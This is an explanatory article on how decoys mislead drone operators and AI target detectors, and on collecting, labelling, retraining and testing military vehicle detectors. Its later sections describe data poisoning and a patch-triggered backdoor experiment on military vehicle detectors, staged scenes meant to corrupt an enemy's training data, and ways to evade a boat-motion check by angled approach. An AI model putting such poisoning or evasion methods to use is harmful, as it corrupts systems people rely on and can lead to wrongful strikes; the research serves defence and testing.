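An operator who approves each strike can reject some decoys but may mistake others for real targets. On 26 January 2026, a Russian BM-35 drone hit a replica F-16 fighter at Kanatove airfield in central Ukraine. Russian outlets reported that it had destroyed a real F-16, according to Charter97's *ВСУ обманули россиян, заманив в ловушку с помощью F-16* (2026). Video of the strike showed a rectangular air intake, which a real F-16 does not have, and Večernji list's *VIDEO Neugodno iznenađenje* (2026) adds that the wings sagged. Ukraine's air force had not used the airfield since July 2022.

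The replica evidently misled some people who watched or shared the video, but it may not have fooled the crew. Life.ru's *Российский дрон уничтожил тренировочный F-16 на аэродроме в Кировоградской области* (2026) quotes a post by Rubicon, the Russian drone unit responsible, saying it had destroyed a mock-up. Soha's *Drone tấn công mô hình F* reports that, according to Russia's defence ministry, reconnaissance had identified the mock-up, supposedly a training aid for ground staff, before commanders ordered the strike. This could be an excuse made after the fact, but it could also be true, since a filmed hit about 180 kilometres behind the front would still demonstrate the drone's range.

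Ukraine's replicas of the Patriot, a US air defence system, are a stronger case. Trevor Alexander and Christopher Burlison, two US air defence officers, describe them in an article for the Modern War Institute at the US Military Academy. Russian officials claimed in May 2025 to have destroyed at least five Patriot systems, and later that year claimed as many as five more. Yet Ukraine had received only seven batteries by October 2025 and was still using Patriots. The officers attribute this gap to the decoys. Exaggeration, or counting a single launcher or radar as a system, may explain some of it, but Russia also continued to devote reconnaissance and weapons to finding Patriots.

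Ukrainian crews build these replicas from painted wood, metal and parts of broken equipment. The replicas do not have to be perfect, because jamming and air defences have pushed both armies towards cheap reconnaissance drones with low-resolution video. A team stays near each replica to move the false radar and launchers. After a strike, the team tends to the wreckage, which encourages the Russians to believe they hit something real. An analyst who studies the video later may recognise the decoy, but by then the real battery may have fired or moved.

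Talanov told BFBS Forces News that doubt slows an operator's decisions even when the operator correctly suspects a decoy. If the operator becomes too cautious, some real launchers will escape while someone checks them.

Passing the decision to a more general AI model does not remove the problem. In a simulation of drones defending an area, *Engagement-Aware Agentic Pursuit-Evasion* (2026) tested three vision-capable models, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on pictures of civilian drones that served as decoys. Each model misjudged this kind of decoy at least once. All three are small and now well behind the best models, so a stronger model might make fewer mistakes.

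### Heat, radio and repeated observation

A second sensor, such as a thermal camera, can show differences between decoys and real vehicles that an ordinary camera misses. *Multispectral-Polarization-Infrared Multi-Aperture Camouflaged Vehicle Detection* (2026) lists a vehicle's engine, exhaust, tracks and sun-warmed surfaces among the cues in thermal images. An inflatable tank without a heater has no warm engine, but a tank with a cold engine may still be real if it has been parked overnight.

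Heated decoys are meant to fool thermal cameras. At long range, where a tank is only a few pixels long, a heating pad where the engine should be may be enough. At close range, the camera might show that the tracks are cold or that the heat has the wrong shape. A heated shelter is easier to fake than a tank because it only has to look like a warm building with something inside.

Multispectral covers, or the coatings that the same paper mentions, can also hide the heat of real vehicles. If one side covers or coats its real tanks and heats its dummies, a detector that favours warm vehicles will select the dummies.

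Thermal images should be more useful against painted decoys, because a real aircraft casts a shadow that keeps the ground cooler and a flat outline does not. But people can still disagree about what the images show. In March 2026, Israel published infrared video of a strike on what it said was an Iranian Mi-17 helicopter. NDTV's *Did Israel Bomb A Painted Iran Helicopter?* (2026) reports that critics called the target a painting, because its "wings" (presumably the rotor blades) looked unchanged after the blast. According to a note below one of their posts, paint could hardly reproduce the cool shadows in the video. Israel had not commented, and the dispute remained unresolved.

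Repeated observation can expose decoys that look convincing in a single image. The painted jets on Russian airfields lost much of their value when helicopters landed on them. A vehicle that stays in the same place for weeks also looks suspicious. Crews can avoid this by moving their decoys, and Talanov's inflatables take only minutes to set up. Software on a server could compare today's video with last week's, but a drone that searches an area once and attacks has much less to compare.

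Radio signals offer another check, since a working Patriot radar transmits. But Ukrainian Patriot crews strictly limit their transmissions, so a silent radar could be real. False transmissions can also mislead listeners. In January 2025, Maurin pretended over the radio to be in a trench near Pokrovsk and called for help. The Russians intercepted the call, and two minutes later a drone's thermal camera showed two soldiers leaving a bunker with an unarmed third person to search the trench. This revealed that the Russians held the position.

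To pass every check, a decoy needs the right appearance, heat, radio signals and behaviour all at once. Each addition raises its price, and Maurin notes that inflatables with built-in electronics are no longer cheap. Checking with several sensors can therefore help the attacker even if some decoys still fool them, because the defender can afford fewer decoys.

### Checking motion against appearance

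Another approach is to compare how an object looks with how it moves. In *When appearance and motion disagree*, Reifschneider (2026) tested this on the reverse of a decoy, an armed uncrewed boat disguised as a harmless one. Houthi forces have used fishing boats this way in the Red Sea, sometimes with dummies aboard.

In Reifschneider's design, a shore camera identifies the type of boat and radar measures its movement. Software then compares the boat's speed and closing rate, which is how quickly the distance to the protected site shrinks, with limits for that type. For recreational boats, the limits were 21.9 knots for speed and 10.9 knots for closing rate. The closing-rate limit can be lower because a recreational boat may pass a port quickly without heading straight for a ship at its berth.

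No public recordings of real attacks exist, so Reifschneider replaced the final part of recorded journeys by ordinary boats off the US coast with simulated attacks. The table shows how often each check caught a boat that the camera had labelled recreational, when the attack began within four nautical miles.

| Simulated approach | Speed check | Closing-rate check |
|---|---|---|
| Straight in at 15 knots | 12% | 94% |
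| Straight in at 20 knots | 12% | 95% |
| Straight in at about 30 knots | 96% | 99% |
| 20 knots, 60 degrees off the direct line | 11% | 27% |
| 30 knots, 70 degrees off the direct line | 99% | 27% |

The angled approaches show that an attacker could evade the closing-rate check by steering off the direct line. At 20 knots and 60 degrees off the line, a boat closes at 20 × cos 60°, or 10 knots, which is just under the limit. The check stopped flagging such boats once its measurements covered only the angled stretch. A boat traveling at 30 knots has to steer about 70 degrees off the line to stay under the closing-rate limit, but its speed still exceeds the speed limit.

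An attacker can stay below both limits by approaching slowly. From six nautical miles away, this takes at least 31 minutes, which gives the defenders more time to notice the boat by other means. The attacker can also turn straight towards the target at the last moment. When a boat travelling at 20 knots turned one nautical mile from the target, the checks usually detected it, but the median warning was only half a minute.

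The two checks together raised false alarms on 4.9% of ordinary encounters. The rate was 12.3% for recreational boats, which are the most plausible disguise for a fast attack. All of these figures come from simulations that used ship transponder data instead of radar. Real radar loses tracks and mistakes neighbouring boats for one another, so the checks could do worse in a busy port.

The method would be less effective against decoys on land. An armed boat has to approach its target, so its movement eventually reveals it, but a dummy launcher can stand still because real launchers often do. Motion would reveal more on a supply road, where a truck that never moves is unusual. To make a dummy truck convincing there, a crew would have to tow it and risk attack by the drones it is meant to distract.

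## Collecting and labelling new examples

Retraining continues a detector's training on new images, which developers first have to collect and label.

### From a missed truck to a labelled frame

Someone first has to notice that the software made a mistake. A drone operator may see a striped truck cross the screen without a box around it, or an analyst may realise after a strike that the target was an inflatable tank. False alarms are easier to notice than missed detections because the software puts a box on the screen that a person can check. When the software misses a truck, it records nothing, so the error goes unnoticed unless someone was watching that stretch of video.

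Developers then look for more footage of the same thing. This can be slow because units often keep their video in separate databases, according to Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day*, which is based on interviews with more than a dozen developers, drone makers and military insiders.

Next, they choose which frames to label. At 30 frames a second, a truck that stays in view for 20 seconds appears in 600 frames, and neighbouring frames are almost identical. Labelling one frame per second takes a thirtieth of the work, and the resulting 20 images show nearly the same range of angles. One image each of 20 different trucks would be better still.

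Finally, people label the frames, often by correcting boxes that software has proposed, and someone else checks the result. A developer for Ukraine's National Guard who goes by "Walrus" told Euromaidan Press that cleaning, labelling and training are the most expensive and time-consuming part of the job, and that good labels matter far more than a good model. Merlin Hipp, founder of the German company Lancelot Systems, put more weight on quantity and credited the performance of the company's system partly to training on "millions" of videos.

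### Brave1 Dataroom and Avengers Labs

Ukraine has the best documented system for sharing such data, with two platforms that news reports often confuse. Brave1 Dataroom, which the US company Palantir helped build, offers datasets that include ordinary and thermal images of aerial targets, especially Shahed drones. More than 100 Ukrainian companies have access to it, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*. The other platform, Avengers Labs, also covers tanks, artillery, air defence systems and infantry. The ministry says Avengers Labs holds 5 million annotated frames, mostly from DELTA, and continuously receives new ones.

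The Russian state outlet Ukraina.ru objects in *Шесть миллионов кадров* (2026) that five million consecutive frames at 30 a second would amount to only 46 hours of video, though it concedes that millions of distinct scenes would be a colossal resource. The images seem closer to distinct scenes, because Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's defence minister, said they came from tens of thousands of combat flights (Hunder, 2026, *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies’ AI models*). If there were 50,000 flights, that would be an average of about 100 frames per flight.

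Fedorov's announcement on 12 March 2026 opened the data to allies. Britain signed an agreement on 24 August, and the UK government's announcement, *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning technology*, called Britain the first international partner. A month later, Britain's defence ministry invited up to a dozen companies to propose uses for the platform, according to *Ukraine's deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (Livingstone, 2026). Ukraina.ru names Denmark as a second partner.

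The ministry vets each applicant. A company's owners and managers must have no ties to Russia and no businesses there, and the company must not be under sanctions or operate in occupied territory. The ministry anonymises the data and releases it after a delay. Approved companies train their models on it inside a closed computer system and cannot download it. They pay nothing but must license the resulting software to Ukraine's military, according to UNIAN's *Україна "дарує" союзникам 5 мільйонів відео з війни для навчання ШІ*, a summary of a *New York Times* report.

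Most of these details come from governments with an interest in promoting the project, but reporters have confirmed some of them. Méheut and Konovalova (2026), in *Ukraine's Most Potent Weapon*, describe a command post where DELTA's screens marked Russian equipment in green, Ukrainian forces in blue and uncertain cases in orange. When a red frame appeared around a running Russian soldier, a duty officer logged the coordinates. Their account confirms that crews use the detector but doesn't show how often it is right.

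Figures for the size of the archive differ. UNIAN and Slovo i Dilo's *Украина открывает союзникам доступ к более 5 млн видео с поля боя* (2026) both say that Avengers Labs holds more than five million videos, whereas the ministry says frames. *Ukraine is now the world's AI war lab* (Ritters, 2026) reports that allies gained "direct access" to more than two million hours (228 years) of footage, which conflicts with the ministry's account of a closed system. The hours may belong to another archive, because The Japan Times' *Ukraine collects vast war data trove to train AI models* (2024) gave the same two figures for OCHI, a nonprofit system that collects video from more than 15,000 drone crews.

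Accounts of the labelling also conflict. Steckler and Winter-Levy write in *Ukraine’s AI Gambit Shows Middle Powers How to Play a Weak Hand* (2026) that operators with combat experience annotate the data. Ukraina.ru assumes that people labelled it hurriedly with semi-automatic tools. Both could be partly right. No outsider appears to have published a check of the labels, so the share of objects labelled "tank" that were really decoys is unknown.

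### What the labellers never see

Suppose 1,000 newly painted vehicles pass under the cameras and the detector finds 40% of them. If labellers receive only the flagged frames, they see 400 vehicles and miss the other 600. The missed vehicles are the hardest to detect, perhaps because their paint works best or because they appear small in the image. Retraining on the 400 mostly reinforces what the detector can already do.

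The same gap can make a better detector look worse. If developers also take their test images from flagged frames, the old detector scores 100% on them because it selected them. A retrained detector might find 390 of those 400 vehicles and 200 of the hidden 600. It would find 590 vehicles instead of 400, but would score only 97.5% on the test.

Vehicles the detector missed can also harm retraining when they appear in a labelled frame. If a frame shows two trucks and the labeller checks only the box the detector drew around one of them, the other stays unlabelled. Training treats everything outside the boxes as background, so it penalises the detector for reporting the second truck.

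Even labellers who search the whole picture overlook many objects. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (*Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, 2026) had people relabel four widely used collections of street scenes and everyday photographs. Experts then reviewed samples of the images and found that the original labels omitted 11% to 42% of the visible objects. The 42% figure is partly due to regions that the original labellers deliberately ignored. Most of the missing objects were small, partly hidden or crowded together, as vehicles often are in drone images.

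Labelling software has similar trouble. *Auto-Labeling Data for Object Detection* (2025) reports that automatic labels on street scenes were fairly accurate, but that the software missed small or partly hidden objects in heavy traffic. Letting a detector label new images for its own training can be worse. In *Large Self-Supervised Models Bridge the Gap in Domain Adaptive Object Detection* (2025), a detector that did this labelled rare classes such as trucks and buses poorly at the start, and its labels got worse as training continued.

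Drone footage is already selected before any detector runs, because crews fly where they expect targets and when the weather allows. Published footage is filtered again, because armies have little reason to post their failures. *Self-Supervised Real-Time Tracking of Military Vehicles in Low-FPS UAV Footage* (2025) used test videos collected from Telegram, X and YouTube. Some published footage is also fake. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russia is integrating AI models into its cognitive warfare campaign against Ukraine* identified confirmed or suspected AI-altered videos featuring at least 10 Russian regiments and brigades. In some, a blogger credited one brigade with seizing villages more than 10 kilometres beyond the Russian front line.

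Developers can also buy footage labelled by others. The US company Enabled Intelligence sells access to more than 500,000 hours of such footage from Ukraine. UNITED24 Media's *500,000 Hours of Ukraine Combat Footage Are Now Training the Next Generation* says the aim is to save time by eliminating manual validation. A buyer who skips validation inherits any gaps and errors in the labels.

### When a decoy enters the data as a tank

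A strike video does not prove that the target was real, because the attacking drone's footage ends at impact, before it could show whether the object was steel or rubber. A second drone may film smoke afterwards, but dummies can burn too, and Ukrainian crews work on the wreckage of their Patriot replicas to make the loss look real.

Suppose an archive holds 1,000 strike videos labelled "tank", but 150 of the targets were dummies. Retraining on these labels makes the detector more likely to report dummies as tanks. Testing against the same labels also gives wrong scores, because a dummy reported as a tank counts as a correct detection and a dummy correctly ignored counts as a miss.

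The head of one company that trained a model on Avengers Labs data told *The New York Times* that false alarms were below 5% during training. That figure can only measure disagreements with the labels, so if a dummy is labelled "tank", reporting it as a tank does not count as a false alarm.

Because many companies train on the same data, one systematic error can affect all their models. Ukraina.ru makes this argument about misclassified decoys and camouflaged vehicles, and the reasoning is sound, although the outlet has an obvious interest in belittling the project. The error could also spread abroad, since Britain is considering using the data for target identification (Rozouvan, 2026, *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification*).

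Only 0.1% to 2.6% of the original objects in the collections that Penquitt and colleagues examined had wrong class labels. But the cars and bicycles in those pictures were not built to deceive labellers. The rate could be much higher on a battlefield, and it would probably rise as decoys improve.

### Staged scenes and poisoned data

Both armies know that the other side records almost everything its drones see, so either could stage scenes to mislead detectors trained on the footage as well as the drone operators. For example, troops could paint a marking only on dummies until the other side's detector associates it with dummies, and then paint it on real trucks. There is no clear public evidence that either army has done this, and it would be hard to prove from outside.

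Staging scenes in this way would be a form of data poisoning, the deliberate manipulation of training data to make a model behave as the attacker wants. Researchers usually study attackers who can edit the dataset itself, either by changing labels or by altering only the images. In a backdoor attack, the model is supposed to work normally except when a trigger, such as a printed patch, causes it to give the wrong answer.

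Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025), in *AutoDetect*, tested a backdoor attack on military vehicle detectors at TNO. They collected 1,456 public images containing 2,438 objects labelled as civilian cars, military trucks or military tanks. They added a small coloured patch to some of the training images and changed the labels in those images to "military truck". They then further trained two detectors on this data, put the patch on every test image, and counted how often the detectors wrongly reported a military truck.

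The table shows the range of results across nine patch sizes. The F1 score combines precision with the share of real objects found, on a scale from 0 to 100. It was measured on test images without patches.

| Detector | Share of training images poisoned | Attack success | F1 without patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | None | – | 94 |
| YOLOv3 | 30% | 17–29% | 77–86 |
| YOLOv3 | 40% | 35–52% | 62–75 |
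| YOLOv10 | None | – | 95 |
| YOLOv10 | 20% | 5–10% | 88–92 |
| YOLOv10 | 30% | 17–39% | 80–86 |
| YOLOv10 | 40% | 37–50% | 65–77 |

This failed as a hidden attack because it needed a large share of the data, and by the time it worked often, the detector had become so much worse on ordinary images that any competent test would have revealed a problem. Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026) also found in *BadDet+* that changing the training data alone is an unreliable way to plant hidden behaviour in object detectors.

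The patch may not have caused the errors. In many cases, the detectors mistook other objects for military trucks just as frequently without it. The TNO researchers therefore suspect that the wrong labels caused most of the errors.

This makes the experiment more relevant to decoys, which also cause harm through wrong labels. An opponent who plants a decoy needs no access to the dataset, because the other side's labellers mislabel the decoy themselves. Vetting companies and securing servers reduce the risk of tampering with the files, but they don't stop Russian troops from placing decoys in view of a camera.

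The comparison is limited because the TNO researchers labelled cars and tanks as trucks, which contradicted the images and confused the detectors about all three classes. A dummy tank labelled "tank" matches what the image shows, so it should do less damage to the detector's performance on ordinary vehicles. A drop in the F1 score is therefore less likely to reveal the wrong label.

The amount of data needed may also differ. In a training set of 5 million frames, 20% is a million, far more than decoys are likely to supply. But if developers have only 300 pictures of a newly seen launcher, 20% is 60, and a single dummy filmed on a few flights could supply them. It is unknown whether poisoning 20% of one class would have a similar effect, because the experiment varied the share of the whole training set. It also used mostly ground-level photographs and added the patches digitally.

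The same researchers built a program to detect poisoned images. It compresses and reconstructs each image, on the assumption that an out-of-place patch will reconstruct badly. Given one poisoned and one clean military image, it rated the poisoned one more suspicious about 94% of the time. It would help little against decoys, which contain no such patch.

### Searching the unflagged footage

The simplest way to find vehicles that the detector missed is to have labellers check a random sample of the frames it did not flag. Suppose one unflagged frame in 1,000 contains a missed vehicle and a person needs 10 seconds to check each frame. Finding about 100 missed vehicles then means checking 100,000 frames, which takes about 278 hours. This is slow, but the sample also provides an estimate of how many vehicles the detector misses overall, which flagged frames cannot provide.

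The developers would find more trucks per hour by drawing more frames from busy supply roads, but they would then have to correct for the uneven sampling when estimating the overall miss rate. They would also still learn little about vehicles hidden in woods.

In *Simple Supervision Is Hard to Beat*, Zhang, Xu and Agrawal (2026) studied methods that adapt a detector to a new setting by training it on its own labels. When they added human labels for a random 1% to 10% of the new images, average precision rose by 1.7 to 18.3 points. They also tried ten more elaborate ways of using the human labels to improve the detector's own labels, but none consistently did better than simply training on the human labels.

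Active learning is meant to use labellers' time more efficiently. Software scores the unlabelled images by how useful their labels are likely to be, people label the highest-ranked ones, and developers retrain the detector and repeat. Many methods choose images on which the detector is uncertain, such as one where it gives a possible truck a score of 0.45. These methods may pass over a dummy that the detector classifies as a tank with a score of 0.9, or a painted truck that it does not detect.

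*Generative Verification* (Zhang and Gong, 2026) addresses the first of these problems with a second model. This model receives only the pixels inside each box, not the detector's confidence score. Labellers first get the images where its output most strongly contradicts a confident detection. On a large collection of everyday photographs, this raised the detector's score by about one point per round compared with other methods. But the second model would probably also misclassify a good dummy as a tank.

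A different kind of monitor might help find objects the detector misses. *LFA* (2026), a paper on automated driving, trains one to recognise frames in which the detector has overlooked an object. Such a monitor could direct labellers to footage that would otherwise go unflagged, but training it requires labelled examples of missed objects, and it may not recognise misses caused by a new kind of camouflage.

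Active selection does not always beat random selection. With one common detector, *Box-Level Class-Balanced Sampling for Active Object Detection* (2025) found that leading methods did no better than random selection when the researchers measured labelling effort by the number of boxes people had to draw. *From internal representations to model improvement through prediction errors* (2026) proposes starting with a random draw and replacing an image only if there is enough evidence that a similar one would be more useful. For military footage, it would also make sense to choose some images purely at random, because people cannot design a score to find camouflage they have not noticed.

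### Confirming labels and recording their origin

Telling whether a tank is real takes evidence from outside the picture, such as a thermal image, a radio signal or a later flight that films the wreck. None of these sampling methods provides that evidence. *A2A-UAV* (2026), a dataset of drones filmed from other drones, is the ideal case because each drone's class came from flight logs that recorded which drone was in the air. People then checked the labels by hand.

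An enemy does not share its logs, so confirmation takes longer and often fails. Waiting a week for a second flight delays retraining by a week, during which the enemy may change its paint again. If developers keep only confirmed targets, they introduce another selection bias, because a burnt-out tank near the front is easier to confirm than an intact one far behind it. Labelling doubtful vehicles "unconfirmed" would let developers exclude them from the test set without discarding the footage. Developers can also film captured vehicles and their own copies of enemy decoys, which they can label with certainty, although those scenes will be less varied than real missions.

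Double labelling, in which two people label the same frame independently, catches mistakes and exposes doubtful cases. At 30 seconds a frame, one person would need about 42,000 hours to label 5 million frames, and a second person would double that. Penquitt and colleagues used at least 11 people to classify each object. Eleven people per frame would take more than 450,000 hours at the same rate. It is faster to double-label only a random sample and any frames that seem doubtful.

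The labellers' independence matters as much as their number. Penquitt and colleagues found that people tended to accept a class suggested to them, although the effect varied and was weak or absent in one of the street-scene collections. Hiding the detector's suggestion should reduce this bias, but automatic labelling then saves less time. Even 11 independent labellers will probably all mistake a dummy for a tank if it looks exactly like one.

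Software can search for label errors too, but tests may overstate how well it works. *Confident Learning for Object Detection under Model Constraints* (2026) added artificial errors to agricultural images and typically detected more than 90% of the missing and spurious boxes when 5% of the labels were wrong. Penquitt and colleagues found that methods that do well on artificial errors struggle with real ones, which tend to involve objects that are hard to see.

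Some labelling errors will get through, so developers need a way to find and correct them later. They can record which flight each frame came from, who or what proposed the label, who checked it and what evidence confirmed it. If a "launcher" turns out to be a dummy, they can find every frame that shows it, correct the labels and identify the models trained on those frames. Without these records, someone would have to search the archive by eye.

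Keeping these records takes time and creates a security risk, because a list of flights, places and dates could reveal how a unit operates. Ukraine's precautions also make errors harder to trace. A company that trains its detector on Avengers Labs cannot view the footage, so if the detector keeps confusing a wooden mock-up with a howitzer, the company's engineers depend on the people who run the platform to check the frames for the cause.

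## Updating, testing and releasing the model

Once developers have labelled images of a new disguise, they retrain the detector, test it, obtain any required approval and send the new version to the units that fly the drones. Until then, the drones keep using the old detector.

### Three ways to retrain

Suppose developers add 2,000 frames of striped trucks to an archive of 5 million labelled frames. They could train a new detector from scratch on the whole archive. In principle, this means starting from random parameters, although most developers start from a model already trained on public photographs. The detector learns the old and new vehicles together, so it is unlikely to get worse at recognising the old ones. But each pass through the data covers more than 5 million frames, and only 0.04% of them show striped trucks. Unless the developers repeat those frames many times, the detector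 may hardly learn from them.

Fine-tuning starts from the current detector's parameters and continues training on the 2,000 new frames alone. Each pass takes about 1/2,500 of the computation of a pass in full retraining, so fine-tuning is much faster, but the detector may get worse at recognising whatever the new frames leave out.

Developers usually compromise by mixing some old frames in with the new ones. A training pass over 6,000 old frames and 2,000 new ones is still more than 600 times shorter than a pass over the whole archive. But a random draw of 6,000 takes only about one archived frame in 833, so a rocket launcher that appears in only 400 frames would contribute less than one frame on average. Developers can avoid this by drawing a set number of frames for each class and each known disguise.

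### Why a detector forgets

Forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities when a model trains on new examples. It follows from the way training changes the parameters. In its simplest form, each step of fine-tuning is

new parameters = old parameters − η × g_new

Here g_new is the gradient of the error on the new frames, which is the direction in which that error grows fastest, and η is a small number that sets the length of the step. The old frames do not appear in the formula, but the step still affects them:

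change in error on old frames ≈ −η × (g_old · g_new)

The product in brackets is positive if the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, and both errors then fall. If the gradients point in opposing directions, it is negative and the error on the old frames rises. For example, if every truck in the new frames has stripes, the detector can reduce its error by relying more on stripes and less on plain green surfaces. It then gets worse at finding plain green trucks, and the training set has no examples that would correct this.

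Mixing in old frames changes what the training minimises:

total error = (1 − λ) × error on old frames + λ × error on new frames

The share of new frames, λ, is 1 in plain fine-tuning and 0.25 in the example with 6,000 old frames. With a higher share, the model learns the new disguise faster but is more prone to forget what it learned before.

The 2026 comparison of ready-made detectors by TNO and its partners contains a probable case of forgetting. Further training improved one version of RT-DETR on aerial frames but made it worse on ground-level ones. Developers who tested it only on aerial frames would have missed the loss, which would matter on a drone that sometimes flies low along roads, though hardly on one that always looks down.

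TNO's separate experiment with synthetic camouflage, in which most of the training images were unaltered, caused little or no such loss.

Developers sometimes no longer have the old training frames, for instance when a company trained its model on a closed platform and could not export the data. They can then keep a copy of the old detector and, during retraining, penalise the new one whenever the two disagree about ordinary footage. This preserves much of the old detector's ability, but also some of its mistakes.

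### An update that leaves some vehicles out

New footage rarely covers all vehicle types equally. Crews might film hundreds of striped supply trucks before they see a striped rocket launcher. A radar experiment by Shaya suggests that such a gap can make a model worse at recognising the missing types.

The networks had to name 40 types of civilian vehicle in pictures taken at a new depression angle. For each of 30 types, the training set contained 115 pictures from an old angle and 115 from the new one. The other ten types had 230 pictures each, all from the old angle. Shaya repeated the experiment until every type had been among the ten without new-angle pictures, then compared the results with those of networks trained on no new-angle pictures.

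| Old angle → new angle | Missing types, if no type had new-angle pictures | Missing types, if the other 30 had them | The other 30 types |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° → 45° | 71.0% | 68.6% | 85.6% |
| 15° → 45° | 41.0% | 28.7% | 81.1% |
| 15° → 60° | 22.4% | 9.0% | 68.6% |

In both cases, the missing types had the same number of training pictures, taken from the same angle. Only the training data for the other 30 types changed. When the angles were 45 degrees apart, the networks misidentified 89.5% of the missing types' pictures as one of those 30 types and identified 9.0% correctly. About 98% of their wrong answers were therefore among the 30, compared with 77% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Shaya's explanation is that the networks had seen only those 30 types from that angle, so they learned to classify any picture taken from it as one of them.

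An overall score would not show this loss. If all 40 types were equally common, overall accuracy at the new angle would rise from 22.4% to about 54%, even though the missing types had lost more than half of their accuracy.

The same could happen with paint. If only supply trucks have stripes in the new frames, a detector may learn to associate stripes with supply trucks and misidentify a striped launcher as one. The effect could be much larger or smaller in drone video. Shaya also trained each network on the uneven data from the start instead of updating an existing one.

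As a safeguard, Shaya proposes calculating how far the current viewing angle is from that of the nearest training picture of each candidate type, and passing the image to an analyst if the gap is large. This would be fairly easy on a drone that records its height and camera tilt. A similar check for paint is harder, because the software would first have to recognise that the paint is new.

### Synthetic images while real ones are scarce

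Developers can fill some of these gaps with synthetic images, for example by editing stripes onto photographs of a launcher that nobody has yet filmed with them. They can start as soon as the first photographs of the disguise appear. Synthetic camouflage helped TNO's detector, but adding real examples usually still helps.

Liiv, Soodla and colleagues (2026), in *Training with synthetic data for drone detection in thermal imagery*, tested synthetic training data with very few real images. Their detectors had to find small multicopter drones in thermal pictures taken from the ground, a task more like an interceptor's than a truck-hunting drone's. A generative model made 1,362 backgrounds that looked like thermal images, and a 3D program placed glowing model drones in front of them at random positions and angles. Because the program set each drone's position, it could label the pictures automatically.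 It produced 20,000 pictures containing 29,945 labelled drones.

The researchers trained several detectors on these synthetic pictures and then on 100 real ones. Each detector scored higher than it did when trained on the real ones alone. Faster R-CNN, an older design, improved most, from 1.2 to 35.2 on a strict version of mAP. The largest version of RF-DETR reached 71.3.

The synthetic pictures could not replace the real ones. Faster R-CNN was the only detector that performed better when trained without real thermal pictures of drones than when trained on just 100 of them. One likely reason is that real drones heat up unevenly. The sharpness of the heat transitions across a drone varied more than four times as much in real pictures as in synthetic ones.

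Liiv and colleagues also added birds, which can look like distant drones, to the training data to teach the detectors what to ignore. This raised the largest RF-DETR's score only from 71.3 to 72.3. They did not repeat the training runs, so that difference may be due to chance. Faster R-CNN's score fell from 35.2 to 27.8. The test pictures contained no birds, so the scores do not measure whether the detectors became less likely to mistake a bird for a drone.

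The experiment also does not show how many real pictures the synthetic ones replaced. All the detectors trained on pictures of real drones used the same small number of those pictures, so we cannot tell whether 100 real pictures plus 20,000 synthetic ones are as good as, say, 1,000 real pictures.

Unlabelled real images can help train a model. In *Synthetic-to-Real Camouflaged Object Detection*, Luo, Lin and Lin (2025) trained models to outline camouflaged objects, mostly animals, using labelled synthetic pictures and unlabelled real ones. Tracing the outlines by hand took about an hour per picture in one well-known dataset. One copy of the model produced outlines for the real pictures, a second copy learned from them, and the software kept the outlines where the two copies' results matched most closely. Across four models, the average error per pixel was 19% to 35% lower than after training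 on synthetic pictures alone.

A similar method could speed up military retraining, because unlabelled footage arrives before labelled footage. But the method depends on the model's own proposals. If a net hides a truck so well that neither copy of the model detects it, their outputs will match even though both are wrong.

### Testing on civilian vehicles

As Branka Marijan warned, training a detector to find disguised trucks can also make it flag civilian ones.

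Suppose 50 disguised military trucks and 950 civilian trucks use a road in one day. The old detector finds 40% of the military trucks and wrongly flags 1% of the civilian ones. The retrained detector finds 80% of the military trucks but wrongly flags 5% of the civilian ones.

| | Old detector | Retrained detector |
|---|---|---|
| Military trucks found | 20 | 40 |
| Civilian trucks flagged | about 10 | about 48 |
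| Precision | 68% | 46% |

The retrained detector finds 20 more military trucks but flags about 38 more civilian ones. More than half of its reports are now false alarms.

A test with equal numbers of military and civilian trucks would make a rise in false alarms hard to see. With 50 of each, precision would fall only from 98% to 94%. Developers therefore need to measure the false alarm rate separately and apply it to the mix of military and civilian trucks they expect on the road.

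Developers should also check whether retraining made the detector better at telling disguised trucks from civilian ones or only raised its scores for all trucks. Retraining can shift the confidence scores, so a threshold that suited the old version may not suit the new one. To compare the two, developers can raise the new detector's threshold until it again flags 1% of civilian trucks. If it finds 65% of the disguised trucks at that setting, or about 33, with the same 10 or so false alarms, it is clearly better than the old one. If it finds only 40%, lowering the old detector's threshold would have achieved the same result.

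The test also needs enough civilian vehicles to measure the false alarm rate. A detector that wrongly flagged 1% of civilian trucks would have about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of flagging none in a sample of 300. A detector that flags none of the 300 therefore probably has a false alarm rate below 1%. The sample has to contain 300 different trucks, not repeated frames of the same few, and should include the vehicles most likely to be mistaken for targets, such as logging trucks, school buses and lorries with bold patterns on their sides.

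### Testing on old disguises

Developers also need to check that the update has not made the detector worse at recognising earlier disguises. Suppose 60 plain trucks, 30 trucks under nets and 10 with stripes pass the cameras each day.

| Trucks | Number | Found by the old detector | Found by the retrained detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 60 | 54 | 54 |
| Under nets | 30 | 21 | 15 |
| Striped | 10 | 2 | 8 |
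| All | 100 | 77 | 77 |

The overall detection rate is unchanged, but the detector now misses half of the trucks under nets. If the other side went back to using nets on most of its trucks, the retrained detector would do worse than the old one.

Developers can prevent this by keeping a separate test set for each disguise and never training on it. These sets become less reliable over time, because developers who repeatedly pick the version with the best test score favour versions that happen to suit those images. Adding fresh footage to each set helps.

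The software that goes onto the drone needs testing too. Developers often store a detector's parameters at lower precision so that it runs faster on a small computer, and this can change which objects score above the threshold. A test on a powerful server would not reveal this change.

A final check is to run both the old and new detectors on live video while operators keep using the old one. People then review the frames where the two disagree. This shows how the new version handles current traffic before anyone depends on it, although it cannot reveal trucks that both versions miss. If a problem appears after release, units that kept a copy of the old version can go back to it.

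### When changed weapon software needs new approval

Governments also set rules for retesting weapons when their software changes. The best-known public example is the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It covers weapons that select their own targets and weapons that attack targets an operator has chosen. It does not cover unarmed platforms, so it does not seem to apply to a detector that flags trucks from an unarmed reconnaissance drone.

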